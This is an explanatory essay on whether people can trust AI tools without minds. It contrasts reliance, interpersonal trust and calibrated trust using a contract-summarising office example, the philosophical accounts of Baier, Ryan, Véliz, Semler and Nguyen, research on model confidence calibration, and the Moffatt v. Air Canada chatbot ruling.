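# Trusting AI tools that seem reliable: whether a tool without a mind can earn trust, and how much to give it

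## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Philosophers, psychologists and engineers all study trust in artificial intelligence (AI), but they do not all mean the same thing by "trust". Philosophers ask what trust is and whether a machine can deserve it. Psychologists measure how much people trust machines, and engineers try to match that trust to what the machines can do. The subject matters in practice because people who use an AI tool every day and keep getting good results tend to check it less.

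In a hypothetical example, an office has used an AI tool to summarise 200 supplier contracts. Each summary gives the price, the renewal date, the notice period and the limits on liability. Nobody has noticed an error, but staff have fully checked only 40 of the summaries, by reading the whole contract and comparing it with the summary line by line. They read the other 160 summaries, thought they looked sensible and filed them.

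Three separate questions arise here, and they are easy to run together:

- Does a run of good results make the staff trust the tool more? Experiments on users can answer that.
- Is such trust warranted in a thing without a mind? That depends partly on what trust is, which no experiment will settle.
- How much trust should the office give, and for which contracts and clauses?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The staff may trust the tool for bad reasons. Even if a philosopher showed that nobody can trust a tool in the full sense of the word, the office would still have to decide whether to open contract 201.

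### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work, regardless of how you feel about it. An office relies on an AI tool when someone copies a renewal date from the tool's summary of a contract into the calendar without opening the contract.

Interpersonal trust is reliance plus something owed, such as goodwill or a commitment that the other party ought to keep. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, illustrates the difference with a client who knows that his tax adviser is slapdash, but also that the adviser's boss regularly audits the work, so the tax return will come out right. The client has good reason to rely on the adviser but does not trust him. Pritchard also draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's point that a person can betray us, while a device can only disappoint us. He allows for "object trust", such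 as a driver's trust in a car on a frosty morning, but it consists largely of reliance. Most philosophers treat interpersonal trust as the model and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would accept talk of trust in institutions or robots only where it shares important features with trust between people.

Researchers who study machines in use have a less demanding definition of trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 paper by the engineers Lee and See, defines it as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. This definition doesn't require either side to owe the other anything. So an engineer who reports that pilots trust an autopilot and a philosopher who denies that anyone can trust one may agree on all the facts.

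Ordinary speech is not enough to decide between them. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is evidence that people treat AI as something they can trust, but it does not show whether they are right to do so.

Trustworthiness belongs to the other side of the relation. It consists of the properties that make trust in something deserved, and a system can have them without looking as if it does. A fluent, neatly laid out summary may contain the wrong notice period, and a clumsy one may be right in every figure. For that reason Everett and colleagues set actual trustworthiness apart from three things that are all on the user's side:

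- Perceived trustworthiness is the user's judgement of the system: "these summaries are accurate."
- The attitude of trust is a willingness to rely on it: "I'd be happy to work from them."
- Trusting behaviour is what the user then does, such as entering the date without opening the contract.

Each of these often leads to the next, but not always. Suppose the office manager thinks the summaries are accurate and says in a staff survey that she trusts the tool, yet reads every large contract herself because she could lose her job over a mistake in one. Her colleague calls the tool a gimmick, but on a Friday afternoon, with thirty notice periods still to enter, he copies them all from the summaries. Researchers have found both patterns. Everett and colleagues cite work in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because they see the risk as high. They also cite a cross-cultural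 study whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their own judgements about as much after advice from either.

A survey of attitudes is therefore a poor guide to what people will do, and their behavior is no better a guide to whether they trust a tool. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers often measure trust by counting how often users follow a system's recommendations, which is a measure of reliance. Lee and See had already warned that reliance also depends on workload and the operator's self-confidence. The colleague on Friday afternoon is busy, so the thirty entries he copied don't show that he has come to trust the tool.

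### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's performance, and undertrust falls short of it. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, illustrate overtrust with a person who relies on a navigation system in a situation it clearly can't handle, and undertrust with a person who wrongly ignores an autopilot's warning.

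Trust has to match a tool's capability task by task. Suppose the contract tool gets 99 renewal dates in 100 right but only 80 liability limits in 100. An employee who copies both without checking has roughly the right trust in the dates and far too much in the liability limits. Another, who rechecks every date against the original, trusts the tool too little on dates. A yes or no answer to whether they trust the tool would hide these differences. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions. They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust responds to differences in capability. Someone who trusts a tool that errs once in ten summaries about as much as one that errs once in a thousand has poor resolution.

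These ideas come from research on automated machinery that predates chatbots. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, trace them to studies of machine operators in the 1980s, and in particular to the work of Bonnie Muir. She argued that designers should make a machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive, give operators explicit criteria for judging it, help them decide which jobs to hand over, and correct trust that had become too high or too low. She later tested operators on a simulated industrial process. In Muir and Moray's *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process control simulation* (1996), the operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it didn't affect the system's overall performance.

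Lee and See adopted Muir's notion of calibration and opened their review with accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See call too little trust "distrust", but the later term "undertrust" is better, because a person can trust a good system too little without being suspicious of it.

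Calibration is how well a person's trust matches a system's reliability, so a questionnaire alone cannot measure it. Beltrão and colleagues surveyed people who had watched short videos about facial recognition in policing or in payments, and they suggest that the answer "I trust it completely" may be a sign of overtrust. That answer is a reasonable prompt to look closer, but it would be sensible if the question were about a pocket calculator. Distinguishing overtrust from justified trust requires knowing the system's error rate.

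Measuring an error rate requires someone who can say which outputs are correct. Benk and Sokol centre their criticism on this requirement. In their example, a hiker at a fork in the trail asks an AI tool for advice, and the tool correctly picks the shorter path. The path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and injures his head. The tool was right about the distance, but that was not what mattered most. They conclude that researchers have stretched calibration from well-defined problems to open-ended ones, which have no correct answer to compare with. The objection doesn't apply to renewal dates, because the contract settles what the date is. It would apply if the office began to ask the tool which suppliers to keep. Even for the dates, the office has compared the tool's answers with the correct ones for only 40 contracts.

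### Calibration as a property of the model

Computer scientists also call a model calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) defines a model as calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. This definition doesn't involve the user's trust, and a calibrated model need not be a good one. If the contract tool marked every summary "60% sure" and 60% of the summaries were right, it would be perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

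A model can also be very capable and badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimate its probability of resolving each one. It was to choose only problems it rated at 50% or higher. For the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average probability was 61.7%. The model solved nine, or 10.3%, so its estimates were far too high. They were better at ranking the problems. When each solved problem was paired with each unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher probability in about 71% of pairs. That percentage is rough because there were only nine successes, but it suggests that the probabilities could help a mathematician decide which problem to try first.

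The usual measure of stated confidence is the Brier score. It is the average of (p − y)² over all the answers, where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 language models this way on 200 four-option questions. Someone who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence each time can expect a score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

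That comparison needs care because the score mixes calibration with accuracy. The "60% sure" contract tool would get 0.24, also worse than the guesser, even though its calibration has no fault. But a perfectly calibrated model has an expected score of at most 0.25, so the 0.367 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a clear sign of miscalibration. The finding that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated is weaker than it sounds, because the two models had the same Brier score to three decimal places. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

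The two senses of calibration are connected when a user relies on the model's number to decide what to check, but one kind of calibration does not guarantee the other. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which showing people a model's confidence helped them calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with the model. It is safest to use "calibrated" only for the user's trust and to call the model's number its stated confidence.

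### Sentience, understanding and agency

The question about the office assumes that the tool is non-sentient, and nothing here argues for that assumption. It is also less specific than it may seem, because "has no mind" can mean that the tool lacks any of several different things.

Sentience is the capacity to feel. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as experience that feels good or bad, such as pleasure or suffering, and notes that abilities such as spatial orientation could in principle exist without it.

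Understanding means grasping why an answer is right, which makes it possible to handle new cases. A clerk who understands a notice clause will see that "thirty days before the anniversary of the start date" falls on a different day if an amendment moves the start date. A tool that only matches familiar wording may miss this.

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) starts from a purely functional definition, in which a system has agency if it would change how it acts if it learned that its actions had different effects. If the office let its tool write to suppliers and vary the offer according to their replies until one of them agreed to renew, the tool would have agency in this functional sense, but it would be no closer to feeling anything.

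Philosophers who deny that anyone can trust an AI system seldom argue from its lack of sentience alone. The standard argument, as Everett and colleagues summarise it, is that trust requires a party that can act from goodwill or respond to commitments. That takes agency in a richer sense than the functional one. Pritchard argues instead that an informant who deserves interpersonal trust must believe what they present as true, and that generative AI cannot do so because it does not understand its own output. He acknowledges that some researchers dispute this, and someone who agrees with them could reject his argument while accepting that the tool feels nothing. For anyone who holds that only reliable performance counts, sentience, agency and understanding do not matter in themselves, though a lack of understanding would still matter if it made errors more likely.

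## The view that only beings with minds can be trusted

Philosophers who hold this view accept that a machine can be reliable and that people can sensibly rely on it. But they deny that any run of good results could turn that reliance into trust, because they think trust includes something that a mindless thing cannot give. They disagree about what that is. On some accounts it requires the capacity to feel, and on others it may not.

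### What trust adds to reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier uses the example of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Now suppose that one neighbour has a coach to catch, and Kant has promised to knock on his door at five. Kant oversleeps and the neighbour misses the coach. Because Kant promised, this neighbour has a complaint against him and is owed an apology, unlike a neighbour who missed the coach after merely relying on Kant's walk to tell the time.

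For Baier, trusting people differs from merely relying on them because it means depending on their goodwill, and not only on their habits, fears or self-interest. She imagines a local shop after someone has deliberately poisoned food on its shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go still rely on the shop. They count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits to make him careful. They trust him only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. On this account, trusting someone means accepting that they could hurt you out of ill will or indifference, but not expecting them to.

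Critics have found counterexamples to the idea that trust means relying on someone's goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people seem to trust strangers without assuming that they have any particular goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

Richard Holton focuses instead on the person who trusts, and holds that trust involves a readiness to feel betrayed. Alberto Giubilini, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, applies one of Holton's examples to AI. A rock climber can pull himself up by a rope or take a companion's hand. Even if he thinks they are equally reliable, he will feel betrayed if his companion makes no effort to lift him, but not if the rope gives way. Giubilini adds that the climber could calculate whether the rope will hold, and in principle whether his companion is strong enough, but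 not whether his companion will be willing to try.

Holton's account faces the problem that people can feel betrayed by almost anything. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who thinks that objects can be trusted, replies that people do feel betrayed by objects. A follower of Holton has to explain why this feeling is misplaced. Giubilini argues that betrayal presupposes responsibility, which on the usual view only autonomous and conscious agents have. This makes the account depend on what the rope is, as well as on how the climber feels about it.

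In her early work, Karen Jones argued that trusting someone means being optimistic about their goodwill and expecting them to be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. This expectation explains why trust can be unwelcome. An employee may like that her colleagues think well of her, but resent hearing that they are all counting on her to work the weekend. Jones later dropped the goodwill requirement because, read broadly, it included any positive motive, but she kept the expectation that the trusted person will respond to being counted on.

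Katherine Hawley explains trust in terms of commitments rather than motives. She holds that trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a man who always brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and a colleague who eats the leftovers. If he brings the right amount for himself one day, she goes hungry but has no grievance. If they had planned to eat together and he had told her what he would bring, she could reasonably expect an apology. A shelf has no commitments, so someone who moves a vase off a sagging shelf neither trusts nor distrusts the shelf.

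Hawley's account fits the promise to knock best, because the neighbour need not care whether Kant gets up out of kindness, pride or fear of gossip, as long as he keeps his promise.

### Ryan's case against trusting AI

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) uses distinctions of this kind in an argument about AI. It responds to an expert group appointed by the European Commission, which said in 2019 that the technology itself should be trustworthy, along with the people and organisations behind it. Ryan accepts this for the people and organisations but rejects it for the technology, arguing by elimination.

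Ryan starts with three conditions that he finds in every account of trust. A person who trusts someone with a task is confident that they will do it, believes they are competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it goes wrong. AI can meet all three. Passengers can be confident that a self-driving car will get them home, the car can be competent to do so, and they will suffer if it fails. Where a system is not yet competent, Ryan sees an engineering problem rather than a deep philosophical one, and he points out that AI was once poor at chess.

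After that the accounts divide over motive:

- On the rational account, motive doesn't matter. Trusting is predicting, mainly from past behaviour, that the other party will do the task.
- On the affective account, the other party must act out of goodwill and be moved by the trust.
- On the normative account, the other party must be committed to doing what it ought to do.

Ryan argues that AI fails the affective account because it feels nothing, so it doesn't care that someone is counting on it. It fails the normative account because it cannot answer for what it does. To be trusted in this sense, a person must understand what others expect, be free to decide whether doing it is right, and deserve blame if they fail. AI satisfies only the rational account.

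Finally, Ryan denies that the rational account describes trust at all. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, but if they know the reason for it, they will not say that they trust him. Prediction is therefore not enough for trust. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and adds that this is no reason to distrust it.

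The employer example shows that some trust involves more than prediction, but not that prediction alone can never count as trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner separates predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will come through, from affective trust, and treats both as genuine. Lee and See's definition of trust in automation doesn't require goodwill either. Ryan's last step is therefore partly a decision about how to use the word "trust". Faulkner could still accept Ryan's main point, which is that a contract tool has no obligations to the office.

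Ryan also relies on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who points out that competent people with the same evidence should judge something's reliability similarly, but nobody expects them all to place their trust in the same way. People sometimes go on trusting a friend after a lapse, or sign a treaty with a government that broke the last one. Two employees in the office who look at the same 40 checked summaries should arrive at roughly the same estimate of the tool's accuracy. If one of them then gives the tool the benefit of the doubt, as she might with a friend, she is overestimating it, because there is no one to be generous to.

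Mark Coeckelbergh takes a halfway position, suggesting that people can have a "quasi-trust" in machines that seem to them something like another person. Ryan calls this misplaced trust, since it can deceive people about what a system is capable of and obscure the responsibility of the companies behind it. Ryan finds support in a story by Herman Tavani, who imagines riding in an autonomous car with a robot chauffeur while his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. He orders the robot to drive through a red light, and it refuses. Tavani would feel let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because it could only do what it was programmed to do.

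In 2020, Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and called general AI speculative. Many people now use one general model for contracts, computer code and medical questions. That breadth doesn't answer his objection, because handling more kinds of task doesn't give a system feelings or make it answerable for its mistakes. But his description of AI as giving programmed, predefined responses now seems dated, because nobody wrote out in advance what a language model will say about a particular notice clause.

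### What trust is for

Ryan argues from definitions, so anyone who prefers a different definition can reject the argument. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al tries to rule out that response by addressing three objections: that some people do experience trust towards AI, that people trust other non-human things such as animals and institutions, and that trust between humans may be the wrong standard for something as different as a machine.

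His reply depends on what trust does for people. In a summary for general readers, Al's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* follows Jones in tracing trust to people's dependence on one another, which leaves them vulnerable if the help they need doesn't come. Trust reduces that vulnerability, because telling a trustworthy friend "I'm counting on you" gives them an extra reason to help. Expecting a car not to break down doesn't make it more reliable, and Al says that trusting YouTube's algorithm likewise doesn't make it recommend better videos.

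This also explains why animals and institutions aren't counterexamples to his view. A dog can respond to its owner's trust, and a hospital can respond to its patients' trust through its staff. Al accepts the awkward consequence that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if it delivered perfect care. Many patients would still choose that hospital because it is reliable. Al doesn't dispute this, but their choice suggests that what he calls trustworthiness is not always what people most need.

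Al's comparison with cars works better for recommendation algorithms than for chatbots. A chatbot's answer depends on the whole text of the request. If an employee adds that a wrong date will lose the company its lease, the answer may change, perhaps by spelling out the calculation. Al could reply that the chatbot responds to the words and not to the trust, since an employee who didn't trust it at all could type the same sentence with the same result. But people can't see trust directly either, and a good liar can make a friend feel relied on.

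If the friend and the chatbot differ, then, it must be that the friend takes the other person's dependence as a reason to act, while the chatbot's output merely changes when the input does. Al needs to explain why a machine cannot have reasons in this sense.

### Whether acting for reasons requires feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, offers such an account. Her subject is moral agency and not trust, but the two are close, because a person who keeps your secret out of goodwill, or because she ought to, is acting for a moral reason. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves just as a moral person would. It gives to charity and protects the vulnerable, but it feels no empathy, guilt or anything else. Véliz regards algorithms as a limited, real version of such creatures, and denies that either could be a moral agent. With a fourth step added to connect her argument to trust,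 it runs as follows:

1. AI tools feel nothing.
2. What cannot feel cannot value anything.
3. What cannot value anything cannot act for moral reasons.
4. Interpersonal trust requires a party that can act for moral reasons.

It would follow that nobody can trust an AI tool in the interpersonal sense, however good its record.

Véliz explains the second step with a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The robot has no wish to relieve the person's arms and no idea what aching arms feel like, so the person's struggle is an instruction to it rather than a reason. Its designers could give it "values", but these would be items on a list, each perhaps with a numerical weight. On the third step, she follows the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. She does not require much feeling. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with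 a woman in labour because they know what pain is like.

Véliz doesn't claim to prove the first step. She says she can't prove that rocks feel nothing either, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks algorithms do feel.

Some of Véliz's supporting evidence is out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that the only way to change what it does is to program it. An employee can now tell a chatbot that an amendment moved a contract's start date, and it will often correct the notice period. Chatbots also refuse some requests on the ground that complying would harm someone. Véliz can still argue that a system may behave this way without appreciating any reason. But then its behaviour is no longer evidence for her view, and she has to defend steps two and three without it.

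Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues against both steps and replies to Véliz by name. Semler discusses phenomenal consciousness, which means having any experience at all, even one that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, such as seeing a square. This is broader than sentience, so if an entity without any experience could be a moral agent, sentience could not be necessary for moral agency either.

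Semler disputes the claim that valuing requires feeling. She appeals to a common theory that a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. In her example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and wanting it need not feel like anything. An entity without feelings could likewise want other people to be well off, and act on that desire.

The marker is not a strong example, though, because Thea wants it for the sake of something else, and Véliz can say that the chain of desires has to end in something Thea cares about. Semler follows the chain to Thea's desire to share her knowledge and argues that this too may have no particular feeling attached. She allows that a feeling of fulfilment might come at the end. Even if Semler is right, Thea is conscious, and the fact that some of her desires involve no feeling doesn't show that a creature without any feelings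 could have desires.

Semler disputes the third step by breaking responsiveness to moral reasons into parts. An agent has to notice what matters morally, treat it as counting for or against an action, and adjust its decision to fit. For example, someone must do all three when choosing between a quick route home that would injure a bystander and a slower one that would injure nobody. Feelings often help people do these things, but Semler doesn't think any of the three requires them. A person can learn from a third party that someone is in pain, and can do the right thing even when every feeling inclines them not to.

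More fundamentally, Véliz argues that a creature that had never felt pain would not understand what is wrong with causing it. Semler answers that humans have no idea what suffering is like for an octopus, yet they can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Véliz could reply that humans know pain from their own experience, even if they do not know what it is like for an octopus. Semler then asks why a slight acquaintance with pain should let someone understand the whole of morality, when a great deal of third-person knowledge about pain supposedly does not.

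Véliz treats psychopaths as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion doesn't produce moral agency. Semler suggests that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or that defects in their ability to govern themselves rationally, rather than a lack of moral emotion, explain what is wrong. Psychopaths can't settle whether moral agency requires consciousness, because they feel pleasure and pain. No other real example can settle it either. As Semler acknowledges, nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that something could is partly speculative.

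Véliz has one argument that does not depend on examples of this kind. She holds that any set of instructions gives a machine only proxies for moral reasons. A programmer might tell it not to make people cry, but a nurse is right to vaccinate a child even if the child cries. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but other cases will come up that need their own exceptions. This is a serious problem for systems that follow fixed rules. But Semler, answering a similar argument by other philosophers, points out that it concerns how people program machines, not whether the machines are conscious. An unfeeling system that could weigh new considerations as they arose would not have this problem.

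So Véliz's case that moral agency requires feeling and Semler's case that it doesn't are both inconclusive. Humans do seem to need feeling to become decent moral agents, but that doesn't show that other kinds of agents would need it too.

### Sentience or only agency

If Véliz is right, nothing that lacks feeling can be trusted under any account of trust that requires moral reasons. If she is wrong, whether such a thing can be trusted depends on which account is correct.

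Baier's goodwill seems to require sentience if it means friendly feeling. If it means a settled tendency to give weight to another person's interests, an agent of the kind Semler describes might have it. Ryan reads the affective account in the first way, so he thinks a lack of feeling is enough to rule AI out.

In 1996, Jones took a less restrictive view, which did not require the trusted party to be human. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage from that year in which she says that people can rely on machinery but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She required the trusted party to have a will, but she stretched that word to include firms and government bodies.

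Hawley's account seems to require sentience least of all. Firms make and keep commitments every day, and a bank that undertakes to repay a deposit has no feelings about it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hawley herself was sceptical about trust in groups, and Semler concedes that a firm contains conscious people even if it isn't conscious itself. Someone who thinks that trust requires feeling can say that the bank's staff supply it.

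The contract tool does not qualify under any of these accounts. Even if it printed "I guarantee that this date is correct" under every summary, it would not be making a commitment, because an agent that makes a commitment has to treat it as a reason for what it does later and answer for breaking it. The tool starts afresh with each contract, so it does neither. Semler says that simple chatbots are not moral agents on her view, and that artificial moral agents are still a long way off.

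The conclusion that nobody can trust today's contract tool in the interpersonal sense is therefore better supported than Véliz's argument from sentience. It holds even if she is mistaken, because the tool lacks the relevant agency as well as feelings. The stronger claim, that no system without feelings could ever deserve trust, does depend on her argument. That claim would matter most for a future system that kept track of its commitments, weighed other people's interests and changed its plans when they objected.

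### Trusting the makers and deployers

Even if a tool cannot be trusted, the people behind it can be. Ryan gives the example of eBay. Buyers rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest related products, but they trust the company, or people in it, to keep sales fair and deal with fraud. Al gives a practical reason for placing trust in developers and the organisations that use their systems. They can respond to trust and blame, whereas blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn will not change its next route.

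In the office's case, at least three parties have obligations. The company that developed the AI model should have tested it and disclosed its known weaknesses. The vendor that turned the model into a contract tool should have tried it on contracts like the office's. The manager who introduced the tool should tell her staff honestly how many summaries anyone has checked.

A Canadian tribunal dealt with a small dispute of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The real policy, stated on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. The airline argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot had given. The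 tribunal rejected this argument, saying that it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

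The ruling concerned negligence, so it doesn't settle what trust is, but it shows that a company's responsibility depends little on whether its chatbot is an agent. An airline would also be responsible for wrong information from a call-centre employee, who is certainly a moral agent. This weakens one of Véliz's reasons for denying that algorithms are agents. She fears that if people start to blame algorithms, the designers and managers will escape responsibility. Air Canada's argument showed that this danger is real, but a court can hold a company responsible without first deciding whether its software is a moral agent.

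A company can also do wrong in what it tells people about its product. Suppose the vendor advertised the contract tool as accurate throughout, although its own tests had shown that the tool got one liability limit in five wrong. Baier and Hawley would both recognise this as a wrong without needing to show that the tool betrayed anyone, because the vendor invited the office to count on the tool and then let the office down.

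One objection to moving trust from the tool to its makers is that the makers may not understand or control what they built. Andreas Matthias argues that learning machines create a gap in responsibility, because nobody controls the machines' actions enough to be fairly held responsible for them. Companies can use the same argument as an excuse. Technology and Society's *AI vs “AI”* parodies the developer who says the company built the system, but it then learned things and is no longer under the company's control.

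Ryan replies that a company that sells a product is responsible for the harm the product does, whether or not it behaves as designed. If a highly automated car crashed because its decision-making was faulty, he thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to excuse itself by saying the car had acted independently. Some complain that such responsibility slows progress by making companies cautious, but he says this should happen if it makes their products safer.

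This answers Matthias on responsibility but not on trust. By Ryan's own conditions, trusting someone with a task involves believing they are competent to do it. A developer that cannot predict when its model will misread a notice clause can still be responsible for the mistake and pay for it, but the office has no good reason to trust the developer to prevent every such mistake. The office can reasonably trust the developer with things within the developer's power, such as testing the model, publishing the error rates, warning customers about known faults and withdrawing a version that proves dangerous.

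A vendor's honesty therefore doesn't determine how often its tool gets liability limits right. Dorsch and Deroy, who think reliable performance is enough, argue that users need AI systems to communicate their reliability, not to be morally trustworthy. Someone who agrees with Ryan can accept much of that as advice about the tool, while still wanting a trustworthy vendor to report the error rates. When contract 201 arrives, the vendor's good character is a reason to believe its published error rates, but whether to open the contract depends on what those rates are and whether the vendor tested the tool on contracts like this one.

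## The view that a mindless object can be trusted

Accounts like Baier's and Hawley's require the trusted party to have something such as goodwill or a commitment. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, focuses instead on the person who trusts. On his account, trusting something means no longer asking whether it will work, and people can take that attitude to a rope, a phone or the ground as well as to a friend.

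### Trust as no longer asking

When Nguyen walks on ground he trusts, he thinks about other things and doesn't wonder whether the ground will hold. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, he examines the ground before each step. He still relies on the mud, because he has to put his foot somewhere, but he doesn't trust it. He would be glumly disappointed if the mud gave way, but shocked if ground he trusted collapsed, and he would feel betrayed.

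Nguyen defines trusting something to do a task as having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. This attitude has two layers: a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will do the task, and a disposition to brush aside questions about whether to accept that. Nguyen models this on Holton's account of resolutions, in which someone who resolves to go running every morning intends to run and also intends not to let anything deflect that intention. Trust therefore resists some of the evidence against it. For example, someone who trusts the pavement does not start worrying about all of it because one paving stone is uneven.

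This kind of trust comes in degrees and normally covers only particular functions. A person can also suspend it briefly without losing it. If a friend is usually right about films, a person may doubt one claim about a cast list, look it up, and go on accepting everything else the friend says about films. On this account, distrust is active questioning. A person can also be in a neutral state between trust and distrust, with no settled tendency to question or not to, as a hiker might be about an ordinary path.

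Nguyen's best evidence that this attitude is distinct from both belief and reliance comes from a car accident in which another driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards, he would have rated the average driver's goodwill the same as before, and he relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer put them out of his mind. Similarly, beginner climbers may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still be full of worry halfway up a wall. Arno Ilgner trains them by having them jump repeatedly from a little above their last anchor point until falling bores them.

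These cases show that the attitude exists, but a critic could call it confidence or ease and keep the word "trust" for people. Nguyen answers that people already speak of trusting objects. A trail-running manual tells runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles, though they will often have to step on them, and earthquake survivors say the ground betrayed them. Even if this is metaphor, he says, the choice of metaphor needs explaining. He adds that he cares more about the attitude than its name, and the attitude also matters more in an office. An employee who copies a renewal date while thinking "I hope that's right" may notice an odd date that a colleague who has stopped wondering would probably miss.

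### Why people need it

Nobody has enough attention to question everything. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's point that forming an intention settles a question and frees the mind for other things. Someone who has decided where to eat tonight doesn't reconsider with every small change in appetite or bank balance, but would if something major happened, such as the restaurant catching fire. Trust settles questions about things outside the person in the same way, so an experienced climber who has stopped thinking about the rope can think about the climb.

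Memory works this way too. People can only follow a long chain of reasoning if they accept their earlier conclusions without working them out again. Nguyen thinks that trusting an outside source gives it much the same standing as one's own memory. He and his spouse keep a shared shopping list online, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it. He doesn't try to recall who entered each item or ask whether one of them made a mistake. He acts on the list as he would on a memory, which he describes as integrating the object into his own agency.

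The drawback is that anything wrong on the list goes straight into the shopping basket. His spouse can add an item to his plans without asking him, and he notes that Google, which stores the list, could do the same. He compares trust to open borders between two countries, which bring both efficiency and vulnerability. The office is vulnerable in the same way if staff copy a wrong notice period into the calendar and a manager later relies on the calendar to decide when to write to the supplier.

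Nguyen therefore warns against trusting technology freely. He describes a modern form of gullibility, in which people build any new device into their lives without considering how it will change what they notice or what they aim for. For example, a fitness tracker that scores daily exercise can change a person's reasons for exercising.

### Betrayal by memory and by objects

Baier held that a device can only disappoint us, not betray us. Nguyen replies that people feel betrayed by their own memory when it starts to fail, even though memory has made no commitment, has no goodwill, and cannot respond to being counted on. They feel betrayed because their memory worked as part of them and has stopped doing so.

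Nguyen extends this to objects that people have built into what they do. If a shelf collapses, he is annoyed, but if the steering on his car fails or his computer mouse moves erratically, he reacts much more sharply. Farmers depend on the weather but don't treat it as part of themselves, so they feel disappointed by bad weather but not betrayed. Broken commitments, on the other hand, don't always feel like betrayal. Nguyen depends on his university's payroll staff to do their jobs, and if they failed, he might be furious, but he wouldn't feel betrayed.

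The payroll example is a fair objection to treating the feeling of betrayal as simply a response to a broken commitment. But someone let down by a payroll office would be entitled to an apology from it, while nobody is entitled to one from their own memory. Nguyen's account explains the feeling without identifying anyone who has done wrong. He accepts this, saying that objects are not open to moral criticism. He describes the reaction to them as alienation, which is a type of betrayal or at least closely related to it.

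So he disagrees with Baier less than he seems to. He presents unquestioning trust as a form of trust that exists alongside the interpersonal form. People can have either one alone or both at once, as most drivers do towards other drivers. He thinks both count as trust because both extend what a person can do, either by enlisting someone's cooperation or by making a thing a direct part of the person's own activity. Someone who agrees with Ryan that a contract tool owes the office nothing could accept all of this.

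### The old rope and its maker

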